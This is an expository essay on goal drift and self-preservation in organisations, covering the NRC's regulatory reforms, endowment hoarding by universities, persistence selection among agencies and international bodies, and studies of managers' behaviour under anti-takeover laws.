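The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decides whether companies may build and run reactors in the United States. In the May 2025 executive order *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), President Donald Trump accused it of guarding against remote risks while ignoring the harms of doing so, including pollution from other sources of power. He wrote that between 1954 and 1978 the country authorised 133 reactors that were later completed. The NRC had since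 authorised only a fraction of that number, he wrote, and only two of those had entered commercial operation. He attributed the decline to the agency's caution. He also suggested that the NRC had a financial motive for long reviews, because it charges applicants by the hour.

The number of reactors is weak evidence of excessive caution, because utilities had other reasons to stop ordering them, such as high construction costs and slower growth in demand for electricity. The accusation about fees is easier to test, because Trump ordered fixed caps on the hourly fees the NRC can recover. Researchers could check whether reviews get shorter once extra hours bring in no money. However, he also imposed deadlines in the same order, so the two effects will be hard to separate.

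Congress had already told the NRC to pay more attention to the benefits of nuclear power. According to the NRC's *Mission Alignment* (2025), the ADVANCE Act of 2024 required the agency to revise its mission statement within a year to say that regulation would be efficient and would not "unnecessarily limit" nuclear energy or its benefits to society. World Nuclear News' *US NRC adds 'enabling' focus to mission statement* reports that the old statement began by saying that the NRC "licenses and regulates" the civilian use of radioactive materials. The version commissioners approved in January 2025 says that the NRC protects the public "by enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology. The NRC now instructs staff to consider what can go right as well as what can go wrong, which under the rule means counting *B* as well as *H*.

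Christopher Hanson, who chaired the NRC until that month, wanted a more restrained change. In *Chair Hanson's Views on SECY-24-0083* (2025), he argued that the Act had not changed the agency's legal duties. An early draft of the bill would have amended the 1974 law that separated the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion, but Congress changed only the mission statement. Telling the NRC not to limit nuclear power unnecessarily also implies that some limits are necessary. He objected to adding "for the benefit of society and the environment" because the NRC may consider only public health and safety when it decides whether a reactor is safe enough. He added that ideas about what benefits society can change within a few years.

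Trump's order went further than the wording Hanson had defended. It required the NRC to consider nuclear power's economic and national security benefits when licensing reactors, and to decide on any new reactor within 18 months. It also called for staff cuts and a complete revision of the agency's regulations by November 2026. In July 2026 the NRC proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) calls it possibly the most consequential in a generation. By September the NRC had proposed nearly all the new rules, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules*.

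The NRC finalised its first major change to reactor regulations under the order in October. Companies can now support an application with test data from government demonstration reactors, provided they identify any differences that could affect safety, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). A second rule concerns hearings at which members of the public contest a licence. These often took years, but most should now take about a year, partly because they will begin before NRC staff finish their technical review, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). The NRC says applicants still have to meet the same standards.

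In November, the NRC announced a third rule, which limits the work of its independent committee of safety experts to safety-significant issues, including those raised by "truly novel or noteworthy" reactor technologies. The committee's chairman supports the change, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). By contrast, the Challenger commission had wanted to extend the reach of independent reviewers at NASA.

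The most disputed proposal concerns small doses of radiation. For 50 years, power plants and hospitals have had to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even when already below the legal limit. McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power*, reports that the NRC wants to drop this requirement and keep the limits. Plants would have to take stricter precautions as workers' doses approached a limit. Ho Nieh, who now chairs the NRC, said it was removing ambiguity, not lowering safety standards. The worry is that doses will creep up towards the limits, much as work moves towards the limit of safety in Rasmussen's model. The NRC replies that it sets those limits well below the levels associated with health effects.

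The older requirement rests on the linear no-threshold model, in which harm is proportional to dose and no dose is safe. Suppose a dose of 100 units gives one person in 100 a fatal cancer. Under the model, a dose of 1 unit would give one person in 10,000 a fatal cancer. If a million people each received that smaller dose, 100 would die of it, but nobody could distinguish those deaths from the roughly 200,000 that cancer would cause among them anyway. If small doses are harmless, the money spent on preventing them saves nobody. Trump's order says the model lacks a sound scientific basis. Legal Planet's *Trump Goes Nuclear* (2025) takes no position on whether he is right, but doubts that he is qualified to judge.

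Blame avoidance does not explain the concern with small doses very well. Any cancers they cause are as hard to trace as the deaths from a refused drug, so a regulator who cared only about blame could largely ignore them. (A leak makes news even when it harms nobody, so the incentive does not disappear altogether.)

Before 2024, then, much of the NRC's caution served the purpose Congress had given it. The law made it a safety regulator and assigned the promotion of nuclear power to others. A serious accident can do so much harm that a bar of 0.99 or higher may be right. The objection that the NRC gave too little weight to cheap, clean electricity is a criticism of the goal Congress set, not evidence that the agency drifted from it. It would be evidence of drift if officials prolonged a review after they were satisfied about safety, either to earn fees or to avoid signing an approval.

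The ADVANCE Act legitimately revised the agency's goal, since Congress had the right to change it. Whether the president's order was also legitimate depends on whether Hanson was right about what the law allows the NRC to consider. The order has also changed which decisions are risky for the agency. According to *'Independence does not mean isolation'* (Acharya, 2026), Nieh told an energy conference that rising demand for power requires regulators to license reactors faster, though he also defended the NRC's autonomy. A reviewer who finds an unresolved problem in the seventeenth month can no longer expect the deadline to move, unless the applicant is at fault. An investigator looking for self-preservation at the NRC should now check for hasty approvals as well as needless delays.

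It will take a long time to learn from the safety record who was right. Suppose a reactor under the stricter rules has a serious accident once in 10,000 years of operation on average, and looser rules make accidents ten times as likely. A hundred reactors under the looser rules would have a 37% chance of running for a decade without a serious accident, compared with 90% under the stricter rules.

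### University endowments

A university's endowment is a fund that it invests and draws on each year. Economists have justified such funds as a source of steady income and as insurance against bad years. Neither purpose is a reason to cut spending sharply as soon as markets fall. Each year, a typical university pays out 5% of its endowment's average value over the past three years. If an endowment was worth $80 million, then $90 million, then $100 million, the average is $90 million and the payout is $4.5 million. If it then falls back to $80 million, the average and the payout stay the same.

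In *How University Endowments Respond to Financial Market Shocks*, Brown, Dimmock and colleagues (2014) found that after losses, many universities cut endowment payouts below what their own rules implied, but they made no matching change after gains. The working version (Brown, Dimmock and colleagues, 2010) uses data on about 200 American doctoral universities from 1987 to 2009. The researchers knew the exact payout rule at 69 of them. A loss equal to 10% of a university's annual budget reduced that year's payout by about half a percentage point of the endowment's value, relative to the rule. This is a large cut because universities usually pay out only 4% or 5%.

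The cuts came entirely from universities whose endowment was within 10% of its value when the current president took office. Brown and colleagues suggest that presidents want to be able to say the endowment grew under them, because their pay, prestige and future jobs may depend on it. They call this hoarding, and quote the legal scholar Henry Hansmann's view that universities often treat an endowment as "an objective in its own right", which is what sociologists call goal displacement.

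Teaching and research suffered too. After a loss of the same size, universities had 2.9% fewer tenured and tenure-track academics that year than comparable universities with smaller losses, and the number fell by a further 6.1% the next year. They cut secretaries and maintenance workers to a similar extent, but not administrators. Laws that stopped universities from spending some gifts after a fall in value did not explain the cuts in payouts, since the results hardly changed when Brown and colleagues allowed for those laws.

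Rosen and Sappington (2016), in *The Impact of Endowment Shocks on Payouts*, reached the opposite conclusion from a sample of more than 700 universities. They found that an unexpected 10% rise in an endowment raised the next year's payout by about 13%, and that an equal unexpected fall lowered it by about as much. They also objected to how Brown and colleagues identified shocks. If a university keeps its whole endowment in a deposit that pays 3% every year, Brown and colleagues count a positive shock every year, although nothing unexpected has happened. Most of their positive shocks were therefore ordinary years, while nearly all the negative ones came from the crashes of 2001–02 and 2008–09. Comparing ordinary years with crashes could make universities look more sensitive to losses than to gains.

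Rosen and Sappington instead predicted each endowment's value from its two previous values and treated the difference from the prediction as the shock. This is a better definition of a surprise, and their results make it doubtful that hoarding is common. But they also included many smaller colleges, so both studies could be right about the universities they cover. Their objection is weaker against the finding about presidents, because universities near the president's starting value went through the same crashes as the others.

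If that finding holds, it meets the conflict test better than anything in the drug or nuclear cases. The university's own rule provides the baseline, and the decision-makers could see they were departing from it. They kept the fund larger while the university lost staff. But they were protecting a reserve and perhaps a president's record, and the university would probably have survived without the cuts.

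Universities defend their caution by pointing to future students. The economist James Tobin argued in 1974 that trustees should act as if their university were immortal and treat every generation equally. If an endowment permanently loses $20 million, it can support about $1 million less spending each year, and a 5% spending rule phases in that reduction over three years. Fairness to future students therefore justifies following the rule, but not making an immediate cut beyond what it requires.

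Trustees might still have a good reason to go further if they expect markets to keep falling or want money to invest while prices are low. Institutional Investor's *Are Endowments Contrarians?* reports research that found endowments do invest after crises, to the benefit of later students. But cheap shares are just as good an investment for a university whose endowment has doubled under its president as for one whose endowment is close to its value when the president took office. Brown and colleagues found the cuts only at universities in the second position.

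## Selection: how survival becomes a priority that nobody chose

A group of organisations can come to put survival first without anyone choosing it or any organisation changing, if the ones that neglect their own survival close more often. This is persistence selection, a change in a population that occurs only because some of its members last longer than others. It differs from a case such as a university president hoarding an endowment, where someone chooses to put survival first.

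### A worked example

Suppose a country has 200 public bodies. When survival and purpose conflict, 100 of them usually choose purpose and 100 usually choose survival. The purpose-first bodies annoy more ministers and keep smaller reserves, so 6% of them close each year, compared with 3% of the survival-first bodies. After *t* years, 100 × 0.94*ᵗ* of the first group and 100 × 0.97*ᵗ* of the second are left. The last column of the table shows what happens if the government also opens three new bodies of each kind every year.

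| Years | Purpose-first bodies left | Survival-first bodies left | Survival-first share | Share with new bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 54 | 74 | 58% | 57% |
| 30 | 16 | 40 | 72% | 63% |
| 60 | 2 | 16 | 87% | 66% |

After 30 years without new bodies, 72% of those that remain put their own survival first. Each has the same priorities it started with, though a minister might mistakenly conclude that age had corrupted them.

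New bodies limit the effect. If three of each kind open every year, the survival-first total stays at 100, because three survival-first bodies also close each year. The purpose-first total falls towards 50, the level at which a 6% closure rate also means three closures a year. The survival-first share therefore settles at two-thirds. If founders instead open three purpose-first bodies for every survival-first one, the survival-first share settles at 40%, still well above its 25% share of openings.

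No single body in this example has drifted, but the public sector as a whole has, because what it pursues has moved away from its purpose without anyone deciding on the change. To deal with the cause, the government would have to change which bodies close. Retraining the staff of the surviving bodies would not be enough, because the next round of closures would follow the same pattern.

The example assumes that organisations last longer when they put survival first. That is plausible but not certain, since a charity that visibly looks after itself may lose its donors. In that case, selection would favour charities that put their purpose first.

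### Why selection might favour inertia

In *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (1984), the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued that selection favours structural inertia, an organisation's resistance to changing its core features. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Customers, investors and governments prefer organisations that perform reliably and can account for what they do. Organisations that lose this support tend to fail.
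2. An organisation can perform reliably only if its structure is much the same tomorrow as it is today.
3. It keeps its structure the same through fixed routines and through members who take the structure for granted.
4. The same routines and habits make the structure hard to change.
5. The organisations that survive are therefore mostly ones that resist change.

Boin, Kofman and colleagues (2016), in *Does organizational adaptation really matter?*, summarise why researchers in this tradition expect planned change to go badly. Reorganising is expensive and provokes resistance, and leaders know too little about their own organisation to design the right changes. Conditions have often changed by the time they finish.

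Hannan and Freeman counted an organisation's stated goals among its core features. Inertia therefore tends to preserve the official goal. An inert agency may keep serving its purpose after a more flexible one would have abandoned it, but it may also keep serving a purpose that nobody needs any more. The operative goal can change even while the official one stays fixed, as it did in the hospital that Perrow studied.

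Hannan, László Pólos and Glenn Carroll later recast the argument as a theorem in *The Evolution of Inertia* (2004). In outline, the theorem assumes that a change in one unit forces changes in others, that managers see only some of these connections, and that time spent reorganising raises the risk of failure. If each unit that changes forces changes in 0.8 other units on average, one change leads to a total of 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 changes, including the first. A manager who estimates the average at 0.5 will expect only two.

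Underestimating how long a reorganisation will take can be fatal. For example, an organisation that no longer fits its surroundings might have a 5% chance of closing each year. Reorganising might raise that risk to 15% while the work goes on, then lower it to 2%. If the work takes two years, the organisation has a 61% chance of lasting a decade, slightly better than the 60% it would have had without reorganising. If the work takes four years, the chance falls to 46%, so managers who expect two years and need four will close more organisations than managers who never reorganise.

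However, the advantage of inertia depends on the length of the period. Over 30 years, an organisation that spends four years reorganising has a 31% chance of lasting, compared with 21% for one that does nothing. With these figures, selection favours inertia only if conditions change again before the benefits of reorganising outweigh its risks.

### Selection without reproduction

In Darwin's theory, organisms with useful traits leave more offspring, which inherit those traits. Some biologists now argue that selection can also act on systems that have no offspring, such as agencies, forests and political systems. In *Survival of the Systems*, Lenton, Kohler and colleagues (2021) define persistence-based selection as a rise in the frequency of "persistence-promoting properties among survivors" when systems that do not reproduce last for different lengths of time. They add that the longer a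 system lasts, the more time it has to acquire further traits that help it last.

Lenton and colleagues also describe a form of selection that needs only one system. The cybernetician Ross Ashby described a machine that rewired itself at random whenever it went outside set limits, and stopped once it reached a stable arrangement. They call this sequential selection and see something like it in the history of the northern Pueblo region, in what is now the south-western United States. People there made at least four attempts at a stable political order, each of which ended in violence. Relatively stable arrangements emerged around 1300 and lasted until the Spanish invaded two centuries later.

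Sequential selection could also change a single agency. Suppose an agency can work in a way that provokes a reorganisation in 20% of years, or in a quieter way that provokes one in 5% of years. Each time, the reorganisers pick between the two at random. The first way lasts five years on average and the quieter one 20, so the agency spends 80% of its time working quietly although nobody prefers it. If complaints come mainly from people the agency has failed, this selection serves the agency's purpose. If they come mainly from firms that dislike inspections, the agency will gradually stop inspecting them, which is goal drift within one organisation, unlike the example of the 200 bodies.

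These ideas are still mostly untested. Lenton and colleagues say that the theory needs to be stated formally and tested in experiments, and that persistence alone works too slowly to explain rapid recent changes in culture.

*Persistence selection between simulated biogeochemical cycle variants* (Boyle, Moody and colleagues, 2025) describes a computer model of one way selection for persistence could happen. In the model, a nutrient exists in three forms, and four species, A to D, convert one form into another. Two loops recycle the nutrient. The first needs species A and B, and the second needs B, C and D. By-products from A and B slowly use up a chemical reserve. When the reserve runs out, the climate changes abruptly and C can no longer grow. The second loop then collapses, and the A–B loop takes over.

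The A–B loop lasted because its side effects ruined conditions for the other loop. Natural selection within the four species never favoured it over the other. The average nutrient level fell after the A–B loop took over. In a run where the climate responded half as fast relative to the species, the takeover did not happen.

The simulation therefore shows that a system can persist without doing the job better. A large charity might outlast smaller ones if its constant appeals exhausted local donors' patience, whatever it did with the money. But the model contains no organisations, so it applies to them only by analogy. Boyle and colleagues also think the process is uncommon even in nature. Their best guess, from a separate model, is that the necessary events would occur together about one time in 20, and they expect this mainly in rare, major upheavals.

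### Whether persistence counts as natural selection

Biologists disagree about how much of this counts as natural selection. Much of the argument concerns Gaia, the hypothesis that life and its environment form a system that keeps the Earth habitable. There is only one Earth, so this system cannot have evolved through selection among reproducing planets.

One objection is that persistence explains very little. Arthur and Nicholson (2019), in *Selection Principles for Gaia*, simulated many separate ecosystems with mutation switched off, so no new species could appear. Average diversity and population among the surviving ecosystems still rose, for what they call "the trivial reason" that many of the ecosystems with low diversity and population had gone extinct. The 200 public bodies show the same effect. Arthur and Wilkinson (2026), in *Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?*, call selection by survival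 almost a tautology, but useful as a baseline. They think it becomes a real explanation when the surviving systems also change.

In *Selection for Function, Persistence, and Darwinian Evolution*, Thomas, Hamant and colleagues (2026) treat persistence as a way of describing patterns that existing theories already imply, rather than as a new evolutionary process. This description applies where several arrangements exist side by side and an observer can compare them. They warn that improvements may not accumulate when persistence comes without growth or reproduction. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, is more optimistic and argues that reproduction is only one way for improvements to accumulate.

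The arithmetic for public bodies is the same whether or not the process is called Darwinian, and Arthur and Wilkinson likewise say that an explanation can succeed whether or not biologists use that name for it. Whether new bodies copy old ones matters much more. In the worked example, the survival-first share stopped at two-thirds because half of the new bodies put purpose first. If founders instead model each new body on an existing one chosen at random, the newcomers have the same mix as the survivors, and the share keeps rising past two-thirds towards 100%. It would rise faster if founders looked only to long-lived organisations for guidance.

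### How often agencies close

Persistence selection requires closures, but many people believe that government agencies hardly ever close. The Cato Institute's *Who said* traces a famous version of this belief to Senator James Byrnes, who said in a 1933 Senate speech that a federal bureau was "the nearest earthly approach to immortality".

The political scientist Herbert Kaufman tested the idea in *Are Government Agencies Immortal?* (1976). Of the 175 agencies he found in the executive departments he examined for 1923, 148 still existed in 1973 and 27, or 15%, had closed. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) instead reports that 27 of 421 agencies had ended, or 6%, but that total adds 246 newer agencies that Kaufman found in 1973 to the original 175. The newer agencies had to exist in 1973 to be counted, so 15% is the better measure of how many closed over the 50 years.

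Even the 15% is probably too low for agencies in general. Lewis notes that Kaufman's sample left out agencies that closed before 1923 and those that opened after 1923 but closed before 1973. It also covered only executive departments, where agencies may be safer. For example, if a government opened ten agencies a year for 50 years and 3.8% of existing agencies closed each year, a researcher who looked only at the survivors would miss about 275 of the 500.

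Lewis therefore followed 426 agencies that opened between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997, 251 of them had closed. He reports this as 62%, but 251 divided by 426 is 59%, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*. His data cover 6,550 agency-years, so about 3.8% of agencies closed in an average year, compared with about 0.3% of the agencies Kaufman traced from 1923.

Some of that difference depends on what counts as closing. Lewis counted an agency as terminated if the government abolished it with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. In the second case, staff and some of the work often carried on elsewhere. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, for example, it created a Surface Transportation Board to take over many of the commission's duties. *Organizational Demography*, an encyclopedia entry, describes another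 approach, in which even a change of name can count as the end of an organisation's previous form. Its example is the Dutch air traffic service, which took a new name in 1998 and continued its work.

Lewis's findings refute the saying that agencies never die, and they make persistence selection more credible, because selection has little effect when few agencies close. Suppose the yearly closure rates in the worked example were 0.4% and 0.2%, which average to Kaufman's rate. After 30 years, the survival-first share would rise only from 50% to just under 52%. Anyone who thinks agencies are practically immortal therefore needs another explanation for self-protective agencies, such as the incentives of the people in them.

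Frequent closures do not by themselves change the mix of priorities. If half of the bodies put purpose first and both kinds close at 4.5% a year, half of the survivors will still put purpose first. Transfers also weaken selection, because an agency's staff may take their priorities with them to a new office. A closure in Lewis's data therefore does not always remove a way of working from the government.

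### What decides which agencies close

Lewis found that an agency was about 67% more likely to close in a given year if the president belonged to a different party from the president who was in office when the agency opened. The risk was about twice as high when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency, because a threatened agency then had fewer defenders who could help it.

Agencies that Congress created by statute were about half as likely to close as those that presidents or departments set up on their own authority. This two-to-one ratio matches the worked example, but it concerns how an agency began rather than what it prioritizes. Over time, this difference would leave the government with a larger share of statutory agencies, whether or not they served their purposes well.

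Agency closures don't all select for the same behavior. Early in the Eisenhower administration, the agriculture secretary closed the Bureau of Agricultural Economics. Among other grievances, some members of Congress had disliked its predictions of cotton prices. A more self-protective bureau might have kept its forecasts vague. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science and technology, closed in 1995 partly because many Republicans thought it had strayed from its purpose. According to Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, they resented its expansion into subjects outside its original charter, such as health care. Congress has also closed agencies after they failed, as when it abolished the Federal Home Loan Bank Board in 1989 after many of the savings institutions the board regulated had collapsed.

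The economist Anthony Downs claimed in 1967 that "the older a bureau is, the less likely it is to die", because it builds up ties with the groups it serves. If Downs were right, an agency's hazard rate, its chance of closing in a given year if it has survived until then, would be highest at the start and fall steadily.

Carpenter and Lewis instead expected the hazard rate to start low, rise as politicians learned which agencies were ineffective or disloyal, and fall once the worst had been closed. Closing an agency is costly and hard to undo, so politicians wait for evidence, most of which comes from rare events such as scandals and disasters. In Lewis's data, the hazard rate peaked about five years after an agency opened. There were also fewer closures when the government's deficit was high, which suggests that the cost of closing an agency discourages politicians even when they want to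 save money.

The later fall in the hazard rate could happen even if old agencies had not learned to protect themselves. In the worked example without new bodies, 4.5% of bodies close in the first year. After 30 years, the yearly rate has fallen to 3.8% because most of the higher-risk bodies have closed, although no individual body has become safer.

Boin and colleagues tested whether agencies are more likely to survive if they adapt or if they stay the same. They followed 142 independent US federal agencies from 1933 to 2011, of which 74 closed, and used the government's annual manual to track changes to each agency's mission. Overall, neither changing the mission nor keeping it had a clear effect on survival. This gives little support to Hannan and Freeman's theory, at least for agencies of this kind.

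Timing seemed to matter more. An agency that changed its mission a year before Congress passed a law affecting it was about seven times as likely to close that year as one that had not, and an agency that changed its mission two years before such a law was about four times as likely to close. Agencies that changed their mission two years after a law were much less likely to close than others. Boin and colleagues suggest that an agency which changes a mission nobody has questioned attracts attention and appears to have problems. If so, selection favours agencies that wait for instructions, which should limit drift in the official goal.

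The large ratios make the finding look more secure than it is. Early changes occurred in about 1% of the agency-years, roughly 50 cases, and probably only a handful of those agencies closed in the same year. The mission change may also be a result of the coming closure rather than its cause. Officials who hear that Congress is planning to restructure their agency have good reason to rewrite its mission, and the restructuring may then close the agency. Boin and colleagues also acknowledge that a mission statement may hide what an agency really does.

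### International organisations and zombies

International organisations have a similar reputation for permanence. *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) covers 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005. By 2015, 218 of them, or 39%, had ended. Those 218 lasted 23 years on average, and about half lasted less than 20. That average leaves out the survivors, which include 11 of the 24 organisations founded before 1900.

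Here too, an ending often meant a transfer. A successor replaced 61 of the 218 organisations, and another 40 merged with or joined an existing body. Member states dissolved 58, and 48 became inactive. Many endings also had little to do with how an organisation behaved. A war that destroys cooperation among member states can end an organisation whether it serves its purpose or itself. Eight closed between 1910 and 1919, about a fifth of those in existence, compared with one in the previous decade.

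Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that organisations with several broad functions were more likely to survive than those with a narrow purpose. She thinks this is because they can move into other activities when demand for one falls. Since drift is hard to detect when a purpose is broad, selection may preserve the organisations where it is hardest to find. This does not mean that those organisations have drifted, since a body that deals with both trade and transport may do both jobs well.

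Survival is also weak evidence that an organisation works. A zombie organisation still exists formally but does little or none of its work. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018), the political scientist Julia Gray estimated that about 52% of international economic organisations were functioning, 38% were zombies and 10% were dead. About 90% therefore still existed, but little more than half were doing their jobs.

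Many zombie organisations may survive through neglect, which makes them weaker evidence than they seem that organisations put survival first. Closing an organisation can require its member governments to agree, settle its debts and find posts for its staff. If they pay very little to keep it, none of them has much reason to start closing it. The organisation can then last for decades without anyone working to preserve it.

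A dormant organisation can also be worth keeping. Gray argued in 2026 that stagnation can preserve capacity that members may need later. The Arab Maghreb Union, a group of North African states, stopped holding meetings in 1994 after Libya refused to take its turn in the presidency, but resumed activities in 2012. But Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that most organisations inactive for ten years stay inactive, and she generally counts an organisation as dead after that long.

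Whether a dormant organisation is worth keeping depends on how much it would cost to replace. Suppose a dormant secretariat costs $1 million a year and negotiating a new organisation would cost $30 million. Keeping the old one is worthwhile if its members expect to need it more often than about once in 30 years. The case for keeping it is weaker if it discourages governments from setting up something better, or if its staff and contacts have gone and only the treaty remains.

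### Separating selection from drift

An organisation may survive because of devotion to its purpose, legal protection, neglect or luck. Even if old organisations are more self-protective than new ones, that does not show that they have changed, because selection alone can produce the difference.

An investigator has to compare the survivors with their own past to separate the two explanations. Suppose the purpose-first bodies in the worked example choose survival in 20% of conflicts and the survival-first bodies in 60%. The average across all 200 bodies starts at 40%. After 30 years without new bodies, it is about 49% because more of the purpose-first bodies have closed. If the investigator finds that the survivors now choose survival in 60% of conflicts, selection accounts for 9 of the 20 points. The other 11 must come from changes in the survivors' own priorities, and only those 11 are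 evidence of drift within organisations.

Lewis, Boin and colleagues, and Eilstrup-Sangiovanni recorded how organisations began and when they ended, but not how they resolved conflicts between survival and purpose. Their data therefore cannot show whether self-protective organisations last longer. Researchers could find out by choosing agencies that opened in the same few years, scoring how they handled such conflicts in their first decade, and then checking which ones closed. Lewis's list of 426 agencies would be a good source for the sample because it includes the ones that failed.

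## Firms and markets: what competition corrects and what it protects

An agency can outlast its usefulness because a legislature pays for it, but a firm has to earn its money. The standard objection to the idea that firms drift is therefore that a firm which stops serving its customers loses them to a rival, runs out of cash and closes. Giroud and Mueller (2009), in *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?*, quote the economist F. M. Scherer's version, that a firm which cannot avoid losses in the long run "will disappear from the economic scene". On this view, managers who want an easy life can't have one, because competition leaves the firm no money to pay for it.

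Competition punishes a firm for failing customers who can pay, but not necessarily for abandoning its purpose. If a company founded to build cheap homes can earn more from luxury flats, the market may reward it for drifting. Competition also acts slowly on a firm with large reserves, and hardly at all on one with no serious rivals.

### How long companies last

Listed companies disappear quickly. Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015), in *The mortality of companies*, examined more than 25,000 publicly traded North American companies from 1950 to 2009 and found that about half the companies in any group disappeared within a decade. That implies a loss of about 6.7% a year, compared with the 3.8% of US federal agencies that closed each year in Lewis's data. At a loss of 6.7% a year, about 3% of companies would last 50 years.

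Many of these companies, however, disappeared without failing. The Santa Fe Institute, describing the same research, explains that a company's life ends in the data when it merges, is bought or goes into liquidation. A thriving company that sells itself at a high price therefore counts the same as a bankrupt one.

Daepp and colleagues also found that a company's risk of disappearing did not depend on its age or line of business. Persistence selection alone would make the risk fall with age, as in the example of the 200 public bodies. If companies also drifted as they aged, and competition made drifting companies more likely to disappear, the two effects could cancel out. But a constant risk is equally consistent with companies that never drift and mostly disappear through bad luck. Richmond and Roehner (2022), in *On the Mortality of Companies*, used American and British data and found instead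 that the risk falls for the first 20 to 30 years and then rises.

The oldest surviving firms are not a random selection either. Fortune (2026) reports that nearly half of American companies fail within five years, while banks and insurers dominate the list of the country's oldest firms. The historian Richard Sylla points out that many of the dominant companies of the early United States were banks, so the list doesn't necessarily show that finance is unusually good at lasting.

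### Removing the threat of a takeover

Researchers can test whether market pressure keeps managers to their purpose by looking at what managers do when some of that pressure goes away. Firms' lifespans can't show this. One source of pressure is the hostile takeover. If managers run a listed firm badly, its share price falls, and an outsider (a "raider") can buy it cheaply and replace them. Raiders in the 1980s often borrowed the purchase price and repaid it by selling parts of the firm. Between 1985 and 1991, 30 American states passed "business combination" laws, which prevented a new large shareholder from merging the firm or selling its assets for several years unless the board had agreed beforehand.

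Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, used these laws to study what managers want. Each law covered firms incorporated in the state, wherever their factories were. After Delaware passed its law in 1988, for example, they could compare changes at two New York plants, one owned by a firm incorporated in Delaware and the other by one incorporated in California. Both plants faced the New York economy, but only the Delaware firm's managers had the new protection. The data were census records of American manufacturing plants from 1976 to 1995.

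| Outcome | Average level | Change after a law |
|---|---|---|
| Production workers' hourly wages | $7.61 | up 1.3% |
| Office workers' wages | | up about 4% |
| Plants a firm closed or sold each year | 9% | down 2.5 percentage points |
| Plants a firm opened or bought each year | 6% | down 1.9 percentage points |
| Return on capital | 21% | down 0.8 percentage points |

Productivity fell too, by a little over one place in a ranking of 100 plants in the same industry. Firms grew no larger overall, although their head offices took on more staff. Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that the average manager wanted what the economist John Hicks called a quiet life, rather than an empire. Closing an old plant means confronting a union, and opening a new one takes a lot of work.

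This is evidence that managers depart from shareholders' wishes when they can, but not that they put the firm's survival first. Keeping an old plant open preserves part of the firm, but failing to build a new one may shorten the firm's life. The fall in profit is also the least secure result, because it almost vanished when the researchers allowed for the possibility that large and small plants had good and bad years at different times.

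Giroud and Mueller used the same laws to test the standard objection. They measured competition by squaring each firm's share of its industry's sales and adding up the squares. Ten equal firms give a score of 0.1 and two equal firms give 0.5, so a higher score means less competition. On average, the laws reduced firms' operating profit, typically about 7.4% of assets, by 0.6 percentage points. The fall was 1.5 points in the fifth of the sample with the least competition and 0.1 points in the fifth with the most. Wages and overheads rose only where competition was weak. If these results are right, competition corrects managers, but a firm with few rivals can give up a fifth of its profit and stay in business.

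### Managers who play it safe

*Playing it safe?* (Gormley and Matsa, 2016) found behaviour closer to self-preservation. Managers and shareholders often disagree about risk because a manager has one job, while a shareholder can own pieces of many firms. Suppose a firm can take a gamble with an even chance of gaining $30 million or losing $20 million, and a loss would close it. An investor who owned 100 such firms, each taking an independent gamble, could expect to gain $500 million with only about a 2% chance of losing money overall, but each manager would have a 50% chance of losing the firm.

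According to the working version, Gormley and Matsa (2014), firms covered by a state's business combination law held 13% more cash after it passed, and their share prices fluctuated about 5% less. They also bought 27% more companies. About two-thirds of the extra purchases were in new industries, and the firms tended to choose large, growing businesses with plenty of cash. A paint maker that also owns a food company is less likely to fail in a bad year for paint, but its shareholders could have bought food shares themselves. Investors evidently thought so, because the buyer's shares fell an average of 1.2% relative to the market when it announced a deal.

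In Gormley and Matsa's study, the extra purchases came from firms with heavy debts and low cash flow, and from firms whose managers owned a large share of the company or were under 55, and so had more to lose if it failed. Gormley and Matsa argue that these managers were not building empires, since an empire builder would spend most when the firm had money to spare. Managers who made more purchases after a law were less likely to lose their jobs over the following ten years.

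This is the evidence on firms that comes closest to meeting the conflict test. The safer choice was not the best one for shareholders, and managers chose safety at a measurable cost to them. But employees and suppliers, like managers, cannot spread their risks across 100 firms, and some of them may have welcomed the food company.

Bertrand and Mullainathan looked for a rise in diversification and found none. Giroud and Mueller found no rise in acquisitions and no fall in the volatility of firms' cash flow. Gormley and Matsa say the earlier studies missed the purchases because they used faulty statistical methods, including adjusting for variables that the laws might have changed.

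### Doubts about the takeover studies

All of these studies assume that firms had been exposed to takeovers until the laws made them much harder. Karpoff and Wittry (2015), in *Institutional and political economy considerations in natural experiments*, point out that earlier laws had protected many of these firms. Massachusetts, for example, passed a very strong anti-takeover law in 1976, which lost its force when the Supreme Court struck down a similar Illinois law in 1982. Treating Massachusetts firms as unprotected from 1976 until the state's 1989 law is therefore wrong for nearly half of those years.

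Some firms had also asked for the laws. According to Bertrand and Mullainathan, executives of the bus company Greyhound all but wrote Arizona's law. A firm that lobbies for protection probably expects a bid, and may already be in trouble. Karpoff and Wittry re-examined seven outcomes that earlier researchers had linked to the laws, including profit, cash and debt. Once they allowed for other laws, court decisions and lobbying, four of the seven links were no longer statistically significant. In firms that had their own takeover defences, none of the seven was significant. The published version, *Institutional and Legal Context in Natural Experiments* (2018), makes the same general argument. Gormley and Matsa had dropped the firms that lobbied and allowed for other takeover laws, and their results held.

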